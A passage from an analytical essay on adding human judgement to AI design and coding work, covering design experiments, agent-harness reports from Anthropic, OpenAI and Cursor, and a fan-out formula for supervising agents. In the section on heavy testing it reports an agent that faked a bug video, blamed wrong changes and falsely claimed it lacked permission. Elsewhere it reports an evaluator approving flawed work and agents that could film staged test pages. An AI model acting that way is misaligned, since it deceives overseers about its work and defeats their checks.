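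## Experiments that add human judgement to the prompt or the training

An AI judge evaluates work after an agent has made it. People can also apply their judgement earlier, by deciding what goes into the prompt or by correcting the work that a model learns from. Several experiments have measured how much this helps.

### Raw comments or a researcher's findings

Nielsen Norman Group's *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which an AI model designed a one-page form for rebooking a cancelled flight and a multistep checkout for an online shop. For each task, the model received either about 100 raw user comments or a researcher's findings and recommendations based on the same comments. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the experimenters generated eight designs for each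 combination of task and material, or 32 in all.

A person then graded the designs against a scorecard written in advance, without knowing which material the model had worked from. Designs made from raw comments met 69.5% of the criteria on average, and those made from the findings met 77.9%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The gap was 11.4 percentage points for the flight form and 5.5 for the checkout.

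The difference was much larger on some criteria. A few comments about the flight form were complaints about loyalty miles. All eight designs made from the findings told passengers what would happen to their miles if they cancelled, and none of the eight made from raw comments did. In the checkout task, several users complained that items disappeared from the cart. Nearly all the designs made from the findings kept the items and the total visible at every step, but fewer than half of those made from raw comments did. The rest had much the same fault as the tea shop's missing total, even though the model had related complaints in its prompt.

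So having the information isn't enough for the model, just as having information about accessibility wasn't enough for coding agents. Somebody has to decide that a complaint matters when it turns up only a few times in a hundred comments.

A detailed request can replace some of that work. The checkout prompt described a first-time shopper with a discount code who needed a gift within two days. Nielsen Norman Group suggests that this detail made the gap smaller for checkout, since even the designs made from raw comments tended to deal with the discount and the delivery date.

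An AI judge also scored every design blind, as a check on the human grader. After calibration, the two agreed on about 96% of scoring decisions, partly because the scorecard included questions with definite answers, such as whether every step shows the items being bought. The agreement is good evidence that the grades were accurate, but not that the scorecard used the right criteria. If the criteria overlap with the researcher's findings, the score partly measures how well the model followed instructions.

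The experiment also can't show which part of the researcher's work helped. The researcher selected the problems that mattered, recommended what to build, and presumably gave the model much less to read than a hundred comments. Any of these could explain the gain. A recommendation to show the effect on miles is close to an instruction, and a model might follow it without understanding the passengers any better. The researcher also analysed the comments with an AI tool before making the final decisions, so the experiment did not compare human analysis with machine analysis.

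Testing more kinds of material would help separate these explanations. The model could work from findings without recommendations, from the most important comments in the users' own words, or from findings written by an AI alone. If the AI's findings worked as well as the researcher's, the tea shop's owner could tell the agent to summarise the complaints before designing. For now, the evidence favours having a person decide which complaints matter. Even then, the designs missed 22% of the criteria, so somebody would still have to check them.

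### What designers' corrections teach a model

A researcher's findings improve the designs for one product, but designers' corrections could improve every page a model makes afterwards if they are used to train it. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of correction works best. They worked at Apple and recruited 21 professional designers there.

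The designers reviewed web pages made by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. Each spent ten and a half minutes on each of four methods:

- ranking, which meant choosing the better of two pages
- commenting on a page in writing
- sketching, which meant marking a spot on a screenshot and attaching a comment to it
- editing the page directly in design software.

To train reward models, the researchers turned all the feedback into pairs in which one page counted as better. Rankings already had this form. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the page as the designer had asked, and the revision counted as better than the original. For direct edits, the designer's own version counted as better. Six members of the research team then judged a sample of the pairs, choosing the page they preferred without knowing which one had counted as better.

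The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then used each one to train a version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The same six people compared the results blind.

| Feedback | Screens or pairs reviewed | Researchers chose the same page | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all the versions |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
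| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all the versions |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Rankings produced by far the most data but the worst model. The researchers agreed with the designers' rankings at about the rate expected by chance, below the 62% agreement in *DesignPref*. This is perhaps because a program had already removed the weakest pages, keeping 8 of every 32.

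A ranking compares two pages that the model made separately, while an edit compares a page with a version that a designer has spent about three and a half minutes improving. The 76.1% agreement on edits therefore mostly shows that the edits were real improvements that other people could see, which is an advantage for training. It doesn't show that designers share more tastes when they edit than when they rank. Designers spent the same amount of time on each method, so the results also suggest that an hour of sketching or editing is more useful for training than an hour of ranking.

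The order of the versions is less certain than the table suggests. The comparison had 405 votes on six versions, including the original model and one trained without designers' feedback. That is about 135 comparisons per version, so each version's share of wins could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction.

Wu and colleagues give several reasons why richer feedback might teach a model more than rankings do. Designers who rank two pages often have to choose between two flawed ones, and their choice doesn't record which flaw mattered. In the researchers' example, the total on a checkout page is hard to find. One designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. If they ranked those two solutions, they might disagree and give the model contradictory feedback. If each edits the original page instead, both edits teach the model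 that the total should stand out.

Rankings also compare only pages the model has already made. A designer's edit can show the model something it would rarely or never produce, which matters if good designs are unusual.

Sketches also have the advantage of being specific. Designers wrote about 42 characters per comment when they could point at the screen and about 87 when they couldn't. Comments on sketches tended to be requests such as "make this text larger", while written comments were more often broad complaints, such as poor information hierarchy. Enlarging text was probably easier for the language model that revised the pages than fixing a hierarchy. A stronger model might make better use of broad complaints, which could narrow the gap between written comments and sketches.

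Direct edits were better than sketches as individual examples, but the designers produced nearly three times as many sketches in the same time. Wu and colleagues think this explains why sketches gave the best model.

The sketches also helped models that had not made the original pages. The researchers used the same reward model, trained on designers' feedback about just 181 screens, to train two other Qwen models, and both improved. The judges preferred designs from the better one, Qwen3-Coder, to those from GPT-5, a much larger model. That is a strong result for so little feedback, but the judges were again members of the research team, they saw only screenshots, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

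In the same test, moving to a newer model helped more than training on designers' sketches, which is a reason not to expect too much from their feedback. Without any sketch training, Qwen3-Coder clearly beat the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, although the two are about the same size. Training on the sketches then improved Qwen3-Coder further, so a developer would want both the newer model and the sketches.

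None of this training dealt with feel, because the reward model scored a single screenshot. Wu and colleagues say that judging interaction would need a system that can open the application and use it.

### Learning one person's preferences

Apple's designers taught the model what they broadly agreed on, but the tea shop's owner may want something else. In work first released in April 2026, Peng and colleagues tried to learn a new user's preferences from eight choices between pairs of screens, which take the user two or three minutes.

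Eight choices are far too few to train a model from nothing, so the method borrows from the 20 raters in the researchers' earlier comparisons. It treats the newcomer as a mixture of those raters. Every rater starts with the same weight, and each choice the newcomer makes changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of rater d = w(d) × p(d) / Σ w(k) × p(k)

Here w(d) is the rater's weight before the choice, p(d) is the probability that the rater would have made the same choice, and the sum runs over all the raters. Suppose there are only two raters, Ana and Ben, each with a weight of 0.5. Ana would pick a dense page over an airy one 90% of the time, and Ben would 20% of the time. If the shop's owner picks the dense page, Ana's weight rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

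The program chooses each pair to reveal as much as possible about which raters the newcomer resembles, so it would skip a pair on which Ana and Ben would make the same choice. To predict the newcomer's opinion of two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the collection and combines the raters' choices on them, giving more influence to raters with higher weights.

The researchers tested the method by treating each of the 20 raters in turn as the newcomer. After seeing eight of that person's choices, it correctly predicted 62.05% of their other choices, more than any alternative they tried, including GPT-5.2, which got 56.78% from the same eight choices. But the method already got 61.12% without seeing any of the newcomer's choices, by giving the other raters equal weight, so learning about the individual added less than one percentage point.

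No shared standard could have done much better. The raters' choices matched the majority's about 70% of the time, so even a program that always predicted the majority's choice would be wrong about an individual nearly a third of the time. To be more accurate, it would need more information about that person than eight choices provided, as the models trained on a single designer's choices in *DesignPref* had.

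A trial with 12 new users gave a more encouraging result. Each described in writing the kinds of interface they liked, then made eight choices. GPT-5.2 designed screens for 20 new requests, and the users compared screens from four methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How the system produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 41.25% |
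| Used the written description | 47.5% |
| Used the description; an AI judge picked one of 16 designs | 50.9% |
| Used the description; the preference model picked one of 16 | 60.35% |

The AI judge and the preference model chose from the same 16 designs, so the preference model must have been better at choosing. The two picked the same design in only 23 of 240 cases.

But the trial doesn't show how much the eight personal choices contributed, because the preference model also drew on thousands of choices by the earlier raters, which the AI judge did not have. A fifth method that used the earlier raters' preferences but ignored the newcomer's choices would have separated the two effects. The eight choices added little in the first test, so much of the advantage may have come from knowing what people in general like.

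The users' written descriptions did not fully capture their preferences. People who said they liked minimal screens sometimes chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier, and people who wanted expressive designs still rejected ones with poor contrast. These trade-offs are hard to anticipate in a description, which was typically 28 words long, but choosing between two real screens forces people to make them.

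One person's preferences may also shift, since they might notice the layout one time and the colours the next. The method counts a quick, confident choice and a hesitant one equally. It also selects only from designs the generator has already made, so if all 16 checkouts hid the total, the owner would still get a checkout that hid it.

### A speed trial with the answer supplied

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Figma, a design software company, of its own AI tool, Figma Make. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers worked on three changes to a social media app, such as adding a dark mode, and half of each group could use the tool. All four researchers work at Figma, though an outside firm, MeasuringU, recruited the participants and supervised the sessions.

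Among the people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers saved the most time, while the overall saving for designers was small and statistically uncertain.

The trial measured how quickly people could match a picture of the finished screen, so someone else had already made the decisions that call for taste. Participants also rated the quality of their own designs. Stewart and colleagues recommend that future trials use expert ratings and more open-ended tasks.

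People using the tool sent an average of 2.6 to 2.9 prompts for each of the two simpler changes and 5.2 for the hardest, a comment panel that slides up from the bottom of the screen. They sent some of those prompts because the tool had failed to produce an editable design. Still, even people who could see exactly what the result should look like usually had to prompt the tool several times.

### Expert judgement with a score behind it

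The strongest evidence that models can acquire expert judgement comes from AI research rather than design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark takes the problem as given and measures experiment design and interpretation.

It has eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model and modelling human preferences. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code for every model tested, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip.

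Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent and computing budget. At least two experts tried each problem, without using AI to plan or interpret experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. The researchers then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

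If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert on each problem, though how much more is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

The multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results have improved more slowly. The models' improvement over a simple starting solution, relative to the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

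The models' judgement still has gaps. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The researchers also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that used a truly new component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so on these problems good judgement mostly meant choosing and combining known methods well.

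Many of these decisions have no written rule, and experts learn to make them through experience. *TasteVal* is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can't have taste. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not have trained for taste directly, and that it may have improved as a by-product of general progress.

But every experiment in the benchmark produces a numerical score. The researchers deliberately chose problems that a program can score reliably, usually in under ten minutes, so a model can try an idea, check whether the score rises and revise its approach without human feedback.

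For four of the problems, they also hid the scoring method from two older models and gave them no scores along the way. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores, so they too might have done worse without them.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. An agent that invents its own rubric for a checkout page has a similar problem, because the rubric is useful only if the agent correctly guesses what customers care about.

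### Whether interface quality can have such a score

Companies already score interfaces by outcome when they run A/B tests. The tea shop could compare two checkout pages by the share of customers who pay. That share would reflect problems that don't show in a screenshot, such as a slow Pay button, and nobody would have to explain why one page worked better.

For a small shop, the difficulty is time. Suppose 60% of the customers who reach the checkout now pay, and a better page would raise that to 63%. The usual formula for the number of customers needed to see each version is:

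n = 7.84 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The two values of p are the shares of customers who pay, and 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 4,100, so the shop needs about 8,200 customers for one comparison. If 100 people a day reach the checkout, that takes nearly twelve weeks. A retailer with a million a day would reach that number in about twelve minutes, though it would be sensible to run the test for longer to include different days of the week.

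So a very large company could give an agent feedback almost as fast as the programs in *TasteVal* do, if it were willing to experiment on its customers that often. A small shop can't, but it might benefit from a model trained on many other companies' tests. Nobody has made that work well enough yet, and PerceptUI's predictions were too unreliable to replace an A/B test.

Models may get better at this. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 AI experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the next result will equal the last one and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. But these models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. A model that predicts how the tea shop's customers will react usually has no such history.

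A more basic problem is that sales measure quality imperfectly. A checkout that adds gift wrapping unless the customer notices and removes it may bring in more money this month but annoy people who would otherwise have come back. The owner could count returning customers instead, but that takes longer still and depends on much besides the checkout. Some qualities might not affect sales at all. If the purple gradient sells as much tea as any other background, an A/B test gives the agent no reason to replace it, even if it embarrasses the owner.

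An outcome score therefore suits aspects of an interface where customers' behaviour is a good guide to what the owner wants, such as whether people can find the delivery options or finish paying. For the look of the shop, the designers' sketches and edits are more promising training data, because they record what the designers think is wrong and what would be better.

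## Engineers' reports from agents left to build on their own

A company that wants agents to improve a page overnight can't wait twelve weeks for sales figures, so several engineers have tried writing their own standards into the harness as criteria, rules or tests. They leave the agents to build for hours or days, then use the result themselves. They have reported faults that a benchmark would miss because nobody had thought to score them.

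Such reports can prove that something is possible and show how it fails, but they can't show how often it works or fails. The author usually describes a few runs out of an unknown number, and often judges the results too. Several authors also sell the tools they describe, so the failures they admit deserve more weight than their praise. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and coding agents in their reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published an experiment with long-running agents in January 2026. A month later, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* announced that paying customers could use an agent based on that research.

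### A generator and an evaluator

The Anthropic engineer whose rubric penalises purple gradients described the whole project in March. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, began with web pages and two agents, both running on Claude. The generator wrote the page, and the evaluator judged it. Both had the rubric's four criteria in their prompts:

- design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood
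- originality: whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices
- craft: the basics of spacing, contrast and typography
- functionality: whether users can find the main actions and finish a task without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, but its designs were often bland, so Rajasekaran weighted design quality and originality more heavily. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator example designs with detailed scores, to bring its judgement closer to the engineer's.

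Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds. In each round, the evaluator opened the live page in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design or, if the scores weren't improving, started again in a different style. A full run could take four hours.

The scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off. But even the first-round pages, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, looked noticeably better than pages Claude made without the criteria. Some of the benefit therefore came from the written criteria alone, which the tea shop could copy into a prompt for free.

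In one run, Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round the generator had made a polished dark page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth it dropped that design and built a room in perspective, with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen an agent working in a single pass make such a creative leap.

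The run shows that a loop can take an agent well away from the usual template. It is unclear whether the room makes a better website, because the museum was fictional, so no real visitors tried to find information such as opening hours by moving through the doorways, and the criteria put originality above ease of use.

Later designs tended to be better overall, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The designs also became more complex each round as the generator responded to the critiques. An evaluator whose taste is similar but not identical to the engineer's would produce this pattern. A simple precaution is to save every version and let a person choose, which takes a few minutes after a four-hour run.

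The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria unintentionally pushed the designs towards a similar look. Rajasekaran had written the criteria to get rid of one common style, but if many companies copied them, their designs might all end up sharing another.

### The same game maker, built twice

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake at that stage would spread through everything the generator built afterwards. The generator then built one feature at a time.

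Before each stretch of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The evaluator then clicked through the running application, checked its database, and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the work failed and the generator received a detailed list of the problems.

Anthropic compared the single agent's retro game maker, which had a mostly empty window and unresponsive characters, with the three-agent harness's version. The harness received the same one-sentence request and also used Claude Opus 4.5. The planner expanded this request into 16 features, and the agents agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The times and costs in the table come from *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of the project.

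| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Layout | Panels left most of the window empty | Filled the window, in a consistent style |
| Order of steps | Not shown | Still not shown |
| Playing a level | Characters ignored the controls | Characters moved, with some faults |

Rajasekaran could play the game built with the harness, but parts of it still felt wrong. A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it. One level had a wall too high to jump over, so the player got stuck. Some interactions were unintuitive, the layout had small problems, and features deep in the program still had bugs because the evaluator had not tested them thoroughly.

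Neither version showed users the order of steps, which Rajasekaran attributes to a gap in the model's intuition about products. The evaluator's method may have contributed, because it tested the application against criteria it had helped write and so, unlike a new user, already knew what the application was for and what each part did. The agents that tested Android apps found many more faults once they had a list of what to look for, and this evaluator's list apparently didn't include whether a beginner would know where to start.

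The second version had a longer specification, a design guide and an evaluator, and one run of each version can't show which part of the harness helped. The second version also cost 22 times as much, so a fairer test would give the single agent the same $200. It could then make 22 game makers, and a person could check whether any worked.

### Correcting the evaluator

Separating the evaluator from the generator did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it identify real problems, then reason that they weren't serious and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions to prevent them. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this.

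The builds could run without a person only because a person had already put a lot of judgement into the harness. Rajasekaran chose the criteria and their weights, scored the examples, repeatedly corrected the evaluator, and at the end decided which designs were good. This feedback went mostly to the evaluator rather than to individual pages, which saves time if the same evaluator will judge hundreds of pages. For a single checkout, it would probably be better for the tea shop's owner to comment on the page itself.

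The owner would also inherit Rajasekaran's preferences. To replace them, the owner would have to score some examples, read some logs, and notice when a plausible critique was wrong. Using an untuned model as the evaluator would avoid that work, but Rajasekaran's early runs are a warning against it. Figma's AI research lead, Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, similarly complains in Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably. Figma also has a commercial interest in the question.

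### Music from a model that can't hear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during the project, and Rajasekaran simplified the harness for it. The new model could build for more than two hours without splitting the work into separate features, so the evaluator now ran only after the build was finished. Rajasekaran then asked for a full browser-based music production program. The build took about four hours and cost $124.

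In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but reported that several central features were only for show. Users could see clips of music on the timeline but couldn't drag them, and the instruments had no control panels. In its second review, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that effects had sliders where the specification called for graphs. The generator had missed these problems, so the evaluator was still useful.

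An agent can find each of those faults by looking and clicking, but it can't find a dull melody that way, and Claude couldn't hear one. Rajasekaran did make a short piece of music by prompting the finished program's built-in agent, which set the tempo and key, wrote a melody, added drums and reverb, and adjusted the mix. Rajasekaran thought the agent's composing needed a lot of work.

Both models in these experiments are now old. The newer one, Opus 4.6, already no longer needed the evaluator for some tasks because it could do them reliably alone. Rajasekaran concludes that engineers should remove parts of a harness when newer models no longer need them. Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic's Applied AI team gave the same advice in a later talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

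That advice is easier to follow for functions than for taste. If an engineer removes the evaluator, a test can show whether the record button still works, but someone has to look at the designs to tell whether they have become blander. Rajasekaran reports that Opus 4.6 built more reliably than Opus 4.5 but does not compare their designs.

### Turning objections into rules

OpenAI has tried a stricter way of recording what engineers like. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started a product in August 2025 and wrote none of its code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex agents. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

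The agents copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up. They then began adding their criticisms of the code to the documentation as rules. If that wasn't enough, they had Codex write a lint, a program that scans code for a forbidden pattern. The lint's error message includes instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

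The team had put all its documentation in one long file, which worked badly. The file took up space the agents needed for the task, went out of date, and made everything seem equally important. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists where to find the rest. Other agents now regularly scan the code for departures from the team's principles and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

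Lopopolo calls some of the rules "taste invariants", but they concern naming, file size, log format and software reliability. Engineers can have good or bad taste in these things, which the code's maintainers will notice but its users won't see. In Morris's terms, the rules protect internal quality. Lopopolo gives no comparable rule for whether a screen looks generic.

The team did find a way for agents to check some aspects of feel. As the agents produced more, people could no longer test all of it, so the team let agents open the application, use it, and read its logs and timings. An engineer could then require that the service start in under 800 milliseconds, or that no step in four important user journeys take more than two seconds. The tea shop could make a similar rule for its Pay button, and agents would check it after every later change to the page. The owner would still have to notice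 the delay first and decide how long a delay was acceptable.

People at OpenAI still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know where human judgement helps most, or whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent for years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the project, argues that a harness can make only part of a developer's experience explicit, and that a good one should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

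### A browser built by two thousand agents

Cursor used far more agents on a project that required less taste. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

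Lin then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried a separate role for quality control, but removed it because it slowed the work more than it helped. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Once a run had begun, nobody could steer it, only stop it. The agents could work for so long without people because a browser comes with unusually good standards. The project contained the official web specifications, the compiler rejected many errors, and agents compared screenshots of their work with a reference image. The tea shop's checkout has no such image until somebody designs and approves the page.

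Outsiders disputed how well the browser worked. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works". A programmer who tried to build it got 34 errors. According to embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow to load. JavaScript, which most modern sites depend on, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it.

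Lin said versions broke because Cursor let agents introduce small errors, which other agents soon fixed. Requiring every change to compile would have forced the agents to wait for one another. That is a reasonable way to run such an experiment, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Cursor published screenshots without identifying a version readers could build and check.

The agents also used existing software libraries for parts of the browser, including page layout, although the aim was to build it from scratch. Lin told Willison that the instructions never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Using libraries would not make any test fail, so the agents could keep doing it until a person objected.

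Armin Ronacher, a programmer who maintains open-source software and uses agents heavily, admired the browser as a demonstration. But in *Agent Psychosis*, published in January 2026, Ronacher called the browser "pure slop with little oversight" and hoped that nobody would ever use it. Lin agrees that Cursor never meant it for real use. Ronacher had spent two months building tools with agents, almost without sleep. Agents made it so easy to produce new tools that polishing or even using them became hard by comparison, and many did not work as Ronacher had imagined.

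A smaller experiment at Cursor is better evidence about feel. Lin reports that a long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster in a forthcoming product. It also added smooth zooming and panning that follow the cursor, with springy movement and motion blur. Cursor accepted the code for release, so presumably somebody there liked the motion. This suggests that agents can produce pleasant motion on long runs. Lin doesn't say how many attempts it took or whether people asked for changes, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the agent.

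### Longer runs with newer models

Ronacher reports in *The Coming Loop* that, as of June 2026, hands-off tools produced worse code by his standards than he had been getting the previous autumn, even with a newer model such as Claude Fable. He blames the length of the runs, because an agent might now work for half an hour or more without a person, whereas he used to steer it much more often.

His main complaint is that agents handle each failure only where it occurs. Suppose the tea shop's program crashes because an order has no delivery address. A good engineer might make it impossible to save such an order. An agent is more likely to add code that handles the missing address, then do the same in the next place that crashes. After fifty such fixes the program seems more robust, but it is harder to understand and still saves orders without addresses.

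*The Coming Loop* and Lopopolo's report differ over who needs to understand the code. Lopopolo accepts code that people find ugly, as long as it is correct and later agents can work with it. Ronacher wants to be able to explain a system to another person without asking an agent first. Both men dislike some of the same habits, though. One of OpenAI's rules requires agents to check data where it enters the program so that later code doesn't have to guess its form. This rule would prevent some of the defensive code Ronacher describes, so part of his trouble may come from running loops without such rules.

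Ronacher has had good results with loops that translate programs into another language, search for faster code, scan for security holes or explore a research question. Some of these tasks have exact tests, but he doesn't think that is the main reason they succeed, since an AI judge can give feedback good enough to keep a loop going. In all of these tasks, the agent either transforms existing code or writes something that nobody will keep. By that reasoning, the tea shop could safely leave agents to make ten rough checkouts overnight, but the page that customers will use for the next three years would need more attention from people.

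### Heavy testing without code review

Ronacher would address bad code with more human involvement, while Luu would replace code review with much heavier testing. The agent that faked an interface bug on video for Luu might seem to be evidence against Luu's approach. Before making the video, it had blamed two or three changes that were obviously wrong and falsely claimed that it didn't have permission to use the normal test environment. Luu discovered the fake only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand.

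This also matters for OpenAI's method, in which Lopopolo's agents record one video of a bug and another of the repaired application. These videos are good evidence only if the agent can't choose what it films. OpenAI's harness starts a separate copy of the real application for each change, which should make it less likely that an agent films the wrong thing by accident, but an agent that can write its own test pages could still film one of those instead. Someone who occasionally repeats a test by hand, as Luu did, might catch this.

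Luu's confidence in testing comes from ten years at Centaur, a processor design company. When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. About 80% of those machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest reran tests that had found bugs. People wrote almost no tests by hand and reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion. According to Luu, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users.

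*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team whose agents work from specifications and test scenarios, and no person reads the code. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change.

Machine-generated tests need a rule to check. Centaur had an advantage over interface designers because a processor's specification defines the correct result of each instruction. The tea shop could have a program fill thousands of random baskets, apply random discounts, press the buttons in odd orders, and check that the total stays visible at every step. The program would search for the missing total far more thoroughly than any person could. This works because the owner can state the rule in a sentence. A program couldn't test a goal like "customers should trust this page" in the same way, because it doesn't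 define what to check.

Even if Luu is right about code review, people can still make the decisions about taste. Someone who ignores the code completely can still take part in those decisions, for example by spending an afternoon buying tea.

### Finding out by using it

Peter Steinberger works in roughly that way. He created OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people talk to through messaging apps, and built it mostly alone, running four to ten coding agents at once. He lets agents choose the names in his code and accepts solutions he would have written differently. But he objects to automating the whole process. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he said a product made that way "misses style, love, that human touch".

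He also gave a practical reason. He starts with a minimal version and plays with it to learn how it feels, which gives him new ideas, so he couldn't have planned OpenClaw in his head and handed the plan to a set of agents. Boehm found something similar about users, who can't describe a screen before they see it, but here the designer is the one who can't describe the product in advance.

Two problems with OpenClaw show what he means. The agent originally replied to every message, which would pass a simple test but felt unnatural in a group chat, so Steinberger gave it the option of staying silent. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026) recounts from a later talk that the agent's WhatsApp messages were too long and didn't read like messages from a friend, so he revised their style. He noticed both problems by using the product in the setting it was made for.

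He also spends time refusing features. An agent can add almost anything from a single prompt, and each addition may seem sensible, but together they can pull a product in different directions. In the later talk he warned against accepting contributions automatically, because agents don't reliably identify which ones fit the project's purpose. An evaluator that grades one feature at a time, like Anthropic's, could approve every feature without checking whether the product needed it.

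Steinberger has since announced on his site, steipete, that he is joining OpenAI, so he too has an interest in how people see coding agents. His remarks are still useful because he argues against complete automation, which a seller of agents would find more convenient to promise.

He may underrate what agents can contribute, though. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an agent wouldn't have thought of the small jokes OpenClaw displays when it starts or updates, such as telling the user that it's cosy in there. But he also said that new users' agents came out "very dry" because of the template files that set their personality. When he noticed this, he asked his own agent to rewrite the templates and put some of its personality into them. He liked the agents that came from the new files, although he had written none of the words.

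## How many agents one person can supervise

Steinberger ran four to ten coding agents at once while building OpenClaw. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of agents one person can keep productively busy. They have been trying to predict it since the early 2000s, and much of what they learned applies to coding agents.

### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring how far a robot stretches its user's attention. They started from two quantities: how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and how much effort it takes to get it going again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe fan-out as roughly one plus the ratio of the two times:

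fan-out = time an agent can be left alone / time each check takes + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 50 minutes and each check takes a person 10 minutes. While it works, the person can check five other agents, so the fan-out is 6. If a better model can work alone for 290 minutes and a check still takes 10, the fan-out is 30.

But 290 minutes of work usually produces more to check than 50 minutes does. If the check grows to 58 minutes, the fan-out is 290/58 + 1 = 6, so one person can still supervise only 6 agents, even though each works alone nearly six times as long.

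Many checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, then 1 minute to review each 10 minutes of its work. A 50-minute run then needs a 10-minute check, which gives a fan-out of 6. With a 290-minute run, the check takes 34 minutes and the fan-out rises to about 9.5. Longer runs raise it further, but it always stays below 11.

So it matters whether a longer run produces more work to judge or better work. Each of Rajasekaran's four-hour design runs produced one web page, which a person could review in minutes. The six-hour run produced a game maker with 16 features, and someone had to try them all to find the faults.

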